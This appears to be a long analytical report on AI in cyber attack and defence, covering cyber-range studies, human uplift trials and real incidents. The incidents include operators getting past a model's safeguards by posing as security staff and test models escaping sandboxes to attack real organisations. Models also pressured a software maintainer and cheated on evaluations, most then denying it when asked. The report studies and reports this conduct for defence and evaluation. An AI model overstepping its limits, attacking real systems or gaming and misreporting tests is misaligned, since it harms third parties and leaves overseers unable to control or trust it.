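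At the technology company, the Opus 4.6 defender changed all the passwords for the main network but left the default passwords on the monitoring systems. The attacker logged in to those systems, which had recorded the password changes, found a new administrator password and took over the domain, the system that manages the company's accounts. Human defenders also make this kind of mistake, and it is easy to add a playbook step for changing the security tools' passwords first.

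This defender slowed the attack, but perhaps by less than the tripled duration suggests. Against it, the attacker extracted the domain's passwords after about four and a half hours. Without a defender, the entire attack took 4 hours and 11 minutes. Most of the extra time therefore came after the attacker was already in a position to do the most harm.

The alias2-mini defender noticed the intruder after about 20 minutes, while Opus 4.6 took about two hours. (The researchers call this ten times faster, but these figures make it about six.) But alias2-mini then ran 66 agents in parallel, changed no passwords, and after four hours locked itself out of its own machine while trying to secure it. The attacker still took 11 machines, as many as it took with no defender. An organisation choosing a defensive tool on detection speed alone would have picked the wrong one here. The researchers had written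 their instructions for Opus 4.6 and didn't adapt them to the smaller model, which may explain part of the difference.

The range with two public bodies, a healthcare provider and a government agency, produced the study's best-known success. Opus 4.6 detected the attacker after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later, and the attacker did not gain control of anything. The 16 machines lost without a defender are not a like-for-like comparison, because that attacker had about 48 hours. In its first undefended session, which lasted a little over four hours, it took only three machines.

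The second defended run on this range casts more doubt on the comparison. The defender, alias2-mini, put its firewall rules on its own computer, watched the wrong part of the network and never detected the attacker. It still finished with a perfect score, because the network's existing strong passwords and login limits kept the attacker from taking any machines. Opus 4.6's perfect score therefore doesn't measure how much it contributed. Opus 4.6 did detect and contain the attacker quickly, but the attack might have failed anyway.

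The researchers' summary states that defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0% and 55%. The 55% comes from the technology company, where Opus 4.6 lost six machines as the defender, compared with 11 lost without a defender. The range excludes the runs with a defender on one machine, in which the attacker captured 60% to 70% of the flags, and the alias2-mini run, in which the attacker took as much as it had without a defender.

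Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They did too few runs to average out luck. The AI attacker was noisy despite instructions to be stealthy, so it was easier to detect than a careful intruder would be. The model used as the attacker is also no longer a leading one.

The researchers argue that ranges with AI defenders will stay useful as models improve, since attackers and defenders benefit from the same advances. This assumes that a better model helps both sides equally. They couldn't test that assumption because they used the same attacking model in every defended run. A test would have to pit older and newer models against each other in every combination and measure whether the attacker's success rate stays level when both sides upgrade.

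### When doing nothing is the best defence

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) penalised defenders for every machine they switched off, which the study above did not do. The researchers, mostly from the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, built a network of 37 virtual machines on Crate, the Swedish Defence Research Agency's cyber range. The fictional network handles maintenance, spare parts and salaries.

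The attacker was Lore, an automated tool that picks its actions with a mixture of machine learning and fixed rules. In its "guided" setting, it took the fastest route to the payroll server and ignored machines off that route. In its "exploratory" setting, it moved more widely through the network. The defender could only shut a machine down or isolate it from the other parts of the network. In some runs, simulated staff sent emails and opened files. Neither the attacker nor the defender used a language model.

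At every step, the defender lost points for each machine the attacker controlled and each one the defender had disabled. The penalty depended on the machine's importance. An office PC had an availability rating of 5 out of 5, so the defender lost 5 points per step for switching one off. With a step every 30 seconds, that came to about 1,200 points for a PC that stayed off for the full two hours. The penalty for isolating it was half as large.

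The researchers compared four automated defenders over 134 two-hour runs. One did nothing, and another followed a simple rule of acting against any machine that showed signs of attack. The other two had learned by trial and error in a simulator, one of them with deliberate false alarms and missed alarms. Five people with experience of reading security logs also did the task. The table gives the average total cost (lower is better) with simulated staff present, followed in brackets by the costs of the attack and of disruption.

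| Defender | Exploratory attacker | Guided attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 10,875 (10,875; 0) | 2,883 (2,883; 0) |
| Simple rule | 12,157 (2,050; 10,107) | 9,525 (1,479; 8,046) |
| Trained without false alarms | 14,270 (1,815; 12,456) | 13,205 (1,435; 11,770) |
| Trained with false alarms | 8,597 (3,032; 5,565) | 5,812 (1,655; 4,157) |
| People | 2,875 (1,806; 1,069) | 2,956 (2,141; 815) |

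When disruption is counted, the defender trained without false alarms is the worst of the automated ones, though it would have been the best in both columns if the researchers had counted only the attacker's gains. Against the guided attacker, every automated defender that took action did more harm than the attacker would have done if left alone. The human defenders also did no better than the defender that did nothing, though only three of them faced this attacker and the difference is tiny.

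False alarms explain much of this. When the network ran without an attacker, each type of attack sign still appeared in 1.7% of steps, or 3.3% with simulated staff at work. Even these rates produce many false alarms, because a defender checks many signs on many machines every 30 seconds. Against the guided attacker, adding the staff roughly doubled the cost of the simple rule and of the defender trained without false alarms. The cost from the attack itself also rose in both cases, perhaps because the defender was busy with false alarms while Lore kept going.

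The people were much better at ignoring false alarms. The disruption they caused cost less than keeping one office PC off for two hours. But only five volunteers took part, and they had nothing to do except watch one network for two hours. A tired analyst responsible for several networks would probably do worse.

The ranking depends on how an organisation weighs a stolen file against a stopped service. Nyberg and colleagues estimate that, against the guided attacker, attack costs would have to count roughly 30% more before any of the automated defenders was worth using. This estimate fits the runs without simulated staff, but the averages in the table imply that with staff present, attack costs would have to count about 3.4 times as much. A ministry that holds the names of informants might accept that weighting, but a hospital might not, because a disabled machine there can be as dangerous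 as a compromised one.

The study does support automated defence in one respect. The researchers sometimes removed machines from the network before a run, and this had no significant effect on any of the defenders. This matters because company networks change often, and a defender that needed retraining after every change would be impractical.

The researchers were also unusually frank about what went wrong. For a number of runs, Lore was broken and hardly attacked, which they at first credited to their defenders. They noticed the fault only when they compared the results with those of the defender that did nothing. From then on, they began each day with an undefended attack to check that Lore still worked. An early version of the command to isolate a machine also cut off that machine's alerts, so the defender could no longer monitor it. The simulated staff could at first turn machines on,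 so they kept restarting computers that the defender had just shut down.

Throughout the study, a fault left the machine where Lore started without monitoring software, so the defenders could not see or remove the attacker there. They had to contain it instead, which was a harder task than the researchers had intended, though not an unrealistic one.

### A playbook that is 30 minutes too slow

These methods also apply to response plans. Suppose an invented electricity company's office network connects to its OT through a single gateway computer. In repeated runs on a range, a model that starts with a foothold in the office network typically reaches the gateway after 90 minutes. The company's monitoring detects the intruder after 40 minutes, but the playbook requires the duty engineer to get approval from two managers before isolating the OT network, and getting that approval takes another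 80 minutes. Disconnecting the gateway then takes only seconds, but the model has typically reached it about 30 minutes earlier.

The company isolates the OT network after 40 + 80 = 120 minutes, so the playbook fails by 30 minutes.

Better monitoring wouldn't help much here, because even if the company detected the attacker instantly, approval would still take 80 minutes and leave only a ten-minute margin. Two other changes look better. The company could let the duty engineer isolate the OT network after a 20-minute check, without waiting for the managers. Or it could keep the approval rule and put an extra login barrier in front of the gateway, which would add an hour to the attack.

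| Minutes from the foothold | Current playbook | Engineer decides | Extra barrier | Both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker reaches the gateway | 90 | 90 | 150 | 150 |
| Company detects the attacker | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Company isolates the OT network | 120 | 60 | 120 | 60 |
| Margin | −30 | +30 | +30 | +90 |

Either repair alone turns a 30-minute deficit into a 30-minute margin, but the two would fail in different circumstances. Suppose a new model works twice as fast at every stage, while the company still needs 40 minutes to detect it. The attacker would now reach the gateway after 45 minutes without the barrier and after 75 with it. If the company only lets the engineer decide alone, it would be 15 minutes late. If it relies on the barrier alone, it would be 45 minutes late, because the faster model also halves the delay the barrier adds. With both repairs, the company would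 have 15 minutes to spare.

The barrier also works only if the attacker cannot get round it. If the model finds another route to the gateway in three runs out of ten, the company still has its 30-minute deficit in those runs. Replaying a recorded attack would not reveal this, because the replay would stop at the barrier every time.

The engineer's new authority has a different drawback, which is that the engineer may isolate the OT network over a false alarm. Suppose the monitoring produces one serious-looking false alarm a month. During the 80 minutes of telephone calls, somebody usually worked out that it was false. With only 20 minutes, the engineer isolates the network in half of these cases, and each time staff have to operate substations by hand for two hours. This results in 12 hours of manual operation a year, while the faster decision saves one hour in a real attack. The barrier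 would not cause any manual operation, but it would slow down login for the maintenance staff who use the gateway every day.

Before the managers choose, the company should run the attack at least ten times under each of the four arrangements, and also run some days with simulated staff and no attacker. It should use its real duty rota and make some of the calls at night. It should look at the spread of the results as well as the typical times. If the model takes 90 minutes on average but only 50 in one run out of five, a company that isolates after 60 minutes will act too late in that run.

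## How simulated results compare with real attacks and human trials

The 90-minute figure in the electricity company's plan came from a cyber range, so the plan's reliability depends on the figure's predictive validity, meaning how well a test result forecasts what happens outside the test. Nobody appears to have published a direct measurement of predictive validity for cyber ranges.

To test how well simulated attacks predict real ones, researchers could have a model attack copies of 20 organisations' networks and then, with the owners' permission, the real networks. Suppose the model breaks into 12 of the copies. If it then breaks into 9 of the 12 matching real networks but only 1 of the other 8, the copies were good predictors, since a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. If it breaks into 6 of the 12 and 4 of the 8, the copies did not help predict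 which organisations were at risk.

Even this experiment would predict only break-ins. Harm also depends on who attacks, which model they use and why. To study harm, researchers would need records of real attempts, including failures. Without such records, the best available evidence comes from individual attacks by criminals and spies who used AI, and from trials in which people try to break into test systems with or without a model's help.

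### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

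The operators got past Claude's safeguards by posing as employees of security firms. Claude then searched the targets' systems, found and exploited weaknesses, moved through the networks and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. The operators chose the targets and approved the move from searching systems to breaking in, the use of stolen logins and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person then spent two to ten minutes on review.

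Those minutes may have mattered a great deal, because the operators had to check Claude's results. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained logins that turned out not to work. On a monitored network, trying a false login could have set off an alarm. The 80–90% estimate therefore doesn't show how far Claude would have got alone.

Anthropic is the only source for most of what is known about the campaign. Check Point Research (2026) notes that independent researchers disputed the disclosure because it contained no technical traces that others could look for. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, and used its account to argue that Claude is crucial for cyber defence. Still, a company has little reason to invent a story in which its own product hacks governments. The campaign probably happened much as Anthropic described it,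 but outsiders can't check how Claude and its operators divided the work.

### The water utility in Monterrey

Better records exist for a Mexican case, in which an attacker compromised nine government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. Gambit Security later recovered material from the attacker's servers. According to Check Point Research, it included 1,088 prompts, which led to 5,317 commands carried out by AI, or about five per prompt. SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* reports that Claude Code carried out about 75% of the remote commands sent to government computers. Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* reports that Claude at first warned the attacker about malicious intent and then complied.

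One victim was a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. Gambit asked Dragos, an OT security company, to analyse that intrusion. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes how the attacker, already inside the utility's office network, told Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that linked the office network to industrial systems and identified it as important, although the attacker had shown no earlier interest in OT. Claude studied the manufacturer's documentation and tried to guess the server's password. The guesses failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the OT.

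On AISI's Cooling Tower range, the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the IT part of the network. In the Monterrey attack, the attacker compromised the IT part but couldn't get past the login to the industrial server. A utility therefore can't assume that an attacker would get stuck where a model did on a range.

The case also shows why people should be careful about crediting a break-in to AI. Gambit found that the attacker had compromised several of the victims with manual methods, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). In those cases, the attacker used the model for much of the work after gaining access.

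Both firms had commercial interests. Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* notes that Gambit had announced $61 million in funding the week before. Dragos advertises its monitoring platform beside the full report, which recommends better monitoring. However, Dragos wrote that current models offered no new OT-specific capabilities and that some public discussion had amplified hype about autonomous attacks on infrastructure. These statements deserve more trust than the recommendation because alarm would have been better for Dragos's business.

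### The newest cases

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, stated that "fully autonomous, end-to-end attacks have not been reported", as quoted by TechInformed. Later cases have come closer to full autonomy. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another, attackers went from one stolen developer login to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours, too fast for the water utility that took four and a half hours to respond. People still set the targets and reviewed what the agents stole.

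Anthropic warns that these cases "aren't typical misuse". *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a broader set of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Users of 69% of these accounts had Claude help develop malware or other attack tools, while users of only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move from machine to machine inside a network. Ranges that start with the attacker already inside the network therefore mainly test this movement between machines, which few of these attackers asked Claude to do.

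But those 54 accounts had unusually high risk scores, and the share of all accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The risk score measures how concerning an account's behaviour was and does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

In November 2026, several national agencies reported attacks by AI agents within days of each other. On 24 November, the Swiss NCSC announced the first confirmed cases in Switzerland in *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* and said that every known attack had succeeded. Two days later, the agency's director, Florian Schütz, said that four of five attacks had succeeded. Three of the five targeted critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded without causing major disruption, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland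 Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). The NCSC said that such agents exploit default or easily guessed passwords and known software flaws.

The UK's NCSC published a similar warning on the same day. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but that none of the weaknesses involved was new. Some of the UK incidents took internet-facing services offline, and others gave the attackers a foothold. Italy's response team observed agents breaking into a large number of systems within a few hours.

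Of the real attacks, the Indian cases least resemble a cyber-range simulation. Attackers altered business records or approval relationships, and legitimate payment systems then paid out money, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). In one campaign, AI agents cut the time between first access and final impact from days to a few hours. India's response team separately reported a different problem, intrusions by AI agents that were being evaluated.

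Published ranges often leave out some methods used in real attacks. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of tests covering web attacks and activity inside networks, excludes phishing, abuse of cloud permissions, attacks through suppliers and manipulation of staff. A bank could stop every attack in such a range and still be tricked into approving a criminal's payment, because the range doesn't test whether staff can be deceived.

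### RAND's randomised trial

Case reports can't show what the attackers would have achieved without AI. Human uplift studies address this by measuring how AI changes people's performance compared with the status quo, usually in a randomised trial (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026).

AISI commissioned RAND to run such a trial on people below expert level. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people took part between September 2025 and January 2026. They ranged from novices to technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Half had access to AI. The challenges formed three complete attack chains and involved attacking networks, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7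 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The effects on completing a whole chain were generally not statistically significant, so they could be due to chance.

A result that is not significant doesn't rule out a large effect. If 8 of 40 novices finished without AI and 15 of 40 finished with it, the difference would be 17.5 percentage points, close to RAND's result, with a 95% interval from about −2 to +37 points. AI might have been useless to these novices or almost tripled the number who finished. The trial could hardly have detected a moderate benefit on the harder chains, because a little help doesn't show up in the results if people still fail.

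Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the models gave them basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than helping equally at every step. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but neither difference was statistically significant. This comparison also leaves out everyone who failed, so the finishers with AI may have differed in skill from those without it.

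Safeguards also hindered the participants who had AI. Half of them had at least one request refused, and 40% of those who were refused had to follow up three or more times. RAND's trial is therefore a better guide to what an ordinary customer could do than AISI's Zero Energy test, which ran without cyber safeguards.

The trial's results were soon out of date. RAND published them in May 2026, about nine months after the release of the newest models in the trial. AISI estimates that the length of task the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, so it would have grown almost fourfold in that time. RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that required no real knowledge of hacking.

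The result reversed sharply, but RAND changed two things at once. The models were newer, and they worked as agents that could run commands, whereas the participants had used chatbots. RAND could separate these effects by running the 2025 models in the same agent. The researchers also operated Claude Code themselves, so the retest did not measure how many novices would succeed with it. Operating it demanded little of the researchers, though, which suggests that many would.

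### A second trial, with agents

In a newer trial, reported in *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did give people an agent. They recruited 40 people and paired them mainly by experience of penetration testing (attacking a network with the owner's permission). One randomly chosen person in each pair could use Claude Code, running the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours to attack identical copies of a test network and report its weaknesses.

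| | Without AI | With AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People or runs | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Average score | 27 | 66 | 76 |
| Average number of valid findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Found weaknesses on internal machines | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Attacked something off limits | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, which is strong evidence that AI helped, but someone working without AI got the highest individual score. People with AI also made 505 attempts to attack something off limits, compared with 8 by people without AI, although four people made most of the 505.

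Yu and colleagues conclude that people and models together get deeper into a network than either does alone. The comparison with people alone is well supported, but the agent ran only once without a person. Seven of the 20 people with AI also found nothing on the internal machines, so an agent that was just as good at getting inside on its own would still fail in about one run out of three.

Several differences between Yu's trial and RAND's could explain the contrast. Yu's participants had an agent and earned points for each weakness, while RAND's had a chatbot and had to finish a whole chain. An ordinary intruder who needs only one weakness might be more like Yu's participants, and a group that needs to reach a particular database might be more like RAND's.

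### Agreement, disagreement and the age of the models

| | Range tests | Reported attacks | Human trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The best models finish alone | AI often does most of the work, while people choose targets and review results | People direct the model |
| Attacker's skill | No human attacker | From lone activists to state groups | From novices to people with testing experience |
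| Targets | Simulated, usually without active defenders | Real, often with familiar weaknesses | Test systems |
| Cost | $168 for a median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy | Rarely known | Up to eight hours of a person's time |

Simulations, real attacks and human trials all suggest that AI can speed up parts of an attack. They differ more on how much skill an attacker still needs. Anthropic concluded from its cases that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, whereas the novices in RAND's study mostly failed.

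The age of the models explains some of this disagreement, since RAND's retest succeeded a few months later. The way people used the models evidently mattered too, because the spies of September 2025 succeeded just as RAND's trial was starting, when both could use models of about the same age. The spies had built a system of agents around Claude, had far more resources, and could abandon a difficult target for an easier one, while RAND's participants had a chatbot and a fixed target.

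Range tests can compare older and newer models on the same targets. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on the same two ranges. In reported attacks, the model, the attacker and the target all change from case to case, so nobody can attribute a trend to the models alone.

A trial's publication date can also be a poor guide to the strength of the model it tested. Yu's trial, published in November 2026, found that the agent needed a person. But it used a weaker model than GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved Zero Energy alone in all 12 attempts that month, so the finding may not apply to the strongest models.

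The most alarming range results also have no real-world counterpart yet. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models up to August 2026, and the November attacks mostly exploited old weaknesses. This is only weak evidence that range results overstate the threat, because attackers may not need the strongest models while so many organisations still use default passwords.

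A better test of whether range scores predict real attacks may be coming. AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones. If that gap holds, a model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra could become available for attackers to download between about March and June 2027. If range scores do predict real attacks, investigators should then find more intrusions into well-maintained networks through previously unknown weaknesses. Such intrusions have already begun on a small scale. In spring 2026, a lone activist used Claude to exploit an undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress and succeeded against at least four sites, according to Anthropic. Investigators would therefore need to track how common these attacks become.

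Ranges may make attacks look too expensive. AISI uses list prices, but the activist worked for a month entirely on stolen access to AI models that somebody else paid for. However, token prices leave out what real attackers spend on servers and staff, as well as their risk of arrest.

### The attacks nobody reports

Four of the five reported Swiss attacks succeeded, but the success rate across all attacks could be far below 80%, because the victims came forward voluntarily and an organisation has much less reason to report an attack that failed. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that agents attacked 1,000 organisations and broke into 20, a success rate of 2%. If a fifth of the 20 victims reported the break-in, and one in a thousand of the other 980 noticed and reported the failed attempt, the agency would hear of four successes and about one failure.

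The same filter hides successful attacks, because Anthropic can see only attackers who use Claude, and no lab can watch a criminal who runs a downloaded model on a private computer. Gambit could study the Mexican campaign because it recovered the attacker's records, but a more careful attacker might have left none. Published cases therefore probably overstate how often attempts succeed and understate how many there are. They may also make attackers look clumsier than they are.

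Investigators can also be wrong about the role of AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that incident reports are rarely enough to tell confidently whether AI assistance or something unrelated caused an apparent trend. Part of the rise since September could be due to investigators now knowing what to look for. That probably doesn't explain all of it, since agencies in several countries described the same kind of attack independently of any AI lab.

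Aguirre and colleagues recommend that labs and threat intelligence teams build a widely accessible database linking AI misuse to malicious activity. To be useful for testing range scores, each entry would need to record the model and its version, what people did, how well the target defended itself, and where the attack stopped. The database would also need to include failed attempts, which labs can sometimes see in their own logs even when the target noticed nothing.

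Authorised attacks on real organisations could fill another gap, because the testers know about every attempt. The UK's NCSC launched a Cyber Adversary Simulation scheme in November 2026 to help the most critical organisations test their defences (Whitehouse, 2026, *CTO at NCSC Summary*). If some of those organisations also let a model attack a copy of their network on a range, researchers could begin comparing results on the copies with results on the real networks.

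## Keeping AI attackers inside the simulation and the results valid

A capable AI attacker on a cyber range can endanger systems outside it. Evaluators run the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which outside systems it can reach, as AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains. The model may break out through a flaw in the sandbox. It may also find a connection left open, mistake a real company for part of the exercise, and attack it. Both happened in 2026. In a third case, the evaluators had deliberately given the models internet access. Nobody ordered these attacks, unlike those by criminals and spies.

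### Three tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of very difficult hacking tasks, with reduced safeguards and no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models, mainly an unreleased research model, got round the isolation. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and then, in search of answers to the test, the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained some private data from Hugging Face and took over an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. OpenAI's customers lost no data.

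According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and was the first to disclose it, on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant this was. OpenAI also had software that checks models' reasoning for signs of dangerous behaviour, but had not switched it on for these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

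OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model with tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It is also building more isolated sandboxes. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish that a severe alert is false within 30 minutes of receiving it.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had broken into real systems in six of them, which made up three incidents and affected three organisations. In the most serious incident, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's production data. In another, Claude published harmful code that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose infrastructure Claude then entered. In the third, Claude couldn't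 reach its fictional target and compromised a real company's application instead.

Irregular had supplied the test environment. In its prompt, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left internet access open. The earliest incident was in April, and the two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what the company added before restarting the tests, including a filter that blocks an action before it runs if the model appears to be trying to escape or has unexpectedly reached the internet.

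AISI discovered its incident on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had run one challenge 122 times, with seven models on two ranges. In ten of those runs, agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. A member of the public also suspected the code and opened it only in an isolated environment.

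AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. It stopped every run within an hour of the alert. It briefed the NCSC later that day, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, whereas Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs at AISI, or 21%. The conditions were so different that neither figure is a general rate. But even at the lower rate, a lab that carried out 20,000 runs would have about a 57% chance of at least one incident.

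### Why the models attacked real targets

Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (how reliably they act as intended). Claude had, after all, received false information about where it was. A month later, Anthropic also blamed two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets new evidence to keep its earlier belief. The other was a willingness to do harm in order to complete a narrow task.

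The records support this later view. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but continued. Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then rejected the idea that it was there, partly because the machines' clocks showed 2026. A newer, unreleased model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, although Anthropic thought it should have stopped sooner. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison of three models.

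AISI researchers then rebuilt the institute's own incident as a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often decided the people it was targeting were simulated and gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers produced similar results.

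The model correctly concluded that the people in this experiment were simulated, but its reasons were bad, and similar reasoning had led it to attack real people in July. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to suspect a simulation. Organisers therefore take a considerable risk if they rely on the model to notice where the range ends.

Tasks that were impossible, or seemed so, made agents more likely to go out of bounds. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. At AISI, some faulty prompts led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. Fixing the tasks would have reduced the problem but not eliminated it, because some agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed.

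Writing for the security company Sophos, McKerchar argues in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that authorising a model to attack one target does not limit where it goes. An agent that a company points at its own systems may also attack the company's suppliers. This risk is greater in a joint simulation, because a bank that copies its network onto a range may also copy its suppliers' addresses and some working passwords. The bank should replace them all before the model starts. Invented names need checking too, since one of the fictional companies in Anthropic's tests shared its name with a real website.

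### AISI's pause and restart

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. In the week of 1 October, it announced that it had completed a first phase of security work with support from the NCSC and could resume most of its testing.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests before the incident. Evaluators now have to justify it each time, and finer controls limit what a model can reach. In July, AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm three days after the first unsanctioned action. AISI has since introduced live monitoring of each run, which can flag or block actions outside the agreed scope.

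The third change is that evaluators now design tests on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and they limit in advance what it could do if it did. They also check that the prompt describes the task correctly and that the intended route works.

AISI had resumed most but not all of its tests, and called the completed work a first phase. Its checks missed the misconfigured router in the Zero Energy range, which was still there in November but gave the models no way to reach the internet.

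Live monitoring may also become less reliable. Monitors usually read both a model's actions and the text in which it plans them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. Evaluators therefore need barriers that work even when the monitor misses something. AISI (2026) concluded the same from its incident, writing that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected".

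### How much internet access to allow

A model tested without internet access may fail for reasons that wouldn't stop a criminal, and a hospital that sees the low score may prepare too little. AISI had given its models internet access for this reason. Evaluators have at least four options.

| Internet access | What the test loses | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | The model can't look anything up or fetch tools | Somebody leaves a connection open by mistake |
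| A stored copy of the web | Recent pages, and any contact with live services | The copy contains answers to the test |
| A few approved services | Most of the web | The model uses a flaw in an approved service to get out |
| Open, with live monitoring | Little | The monitor reacts too late, and outsiders suffer |

OpenAI's July sandbox let models install software through an approved internal service, and the models escaped through that service. Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that by October the company had switched to a stored copy of the web for training its most advanced models. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators who test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to allow no internet access by default. If a test needs access, Anthropic and the evaluator first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop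 a model that leaves the agreed scope.

Evaluators can recover much of the lost realism without connecting the range to the internet. They can run the test offline, read the records to see where the model got stuck, and add whatever it lacked. For example, if the model failed six runs out of ten because it didn't have a common tool, they can install the tool and repeat the test. This takes longer than allowing internet access, and it misses anything the model would have found online that the evaluators didn't think to add. They can account for that gap by treating the score as a minimum. Internet access, by contrast, could let the model escape and attack people who never agreed to take part.

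An open connection can also make a test less valid, because the model may find the answers online.

### Prohibited shortcuts

A week before its own incident came to light, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It counted a run as cheating if the model went beyond the task or broke the rules to reach the goal, for example by searching for a published solution, attacking a system outside the exercise or probing the scoring software. All five models it examined cheated at least once. Most did not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

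According to figures relayed by the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi, GPT-5.4 had the highest rate of attempted shortcuts, at 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest, at 7.8%. These figures count attempts, many of which may have failed. AISI also checks its published results by hand so that shortcuts don't affect them.

Without such checks, cheating can greatly inflate scores. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a study in which the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold. Earlier audits had found far less cheating. NIST, for instance, had found it in 0.3% of the records from one widely used benchmark.

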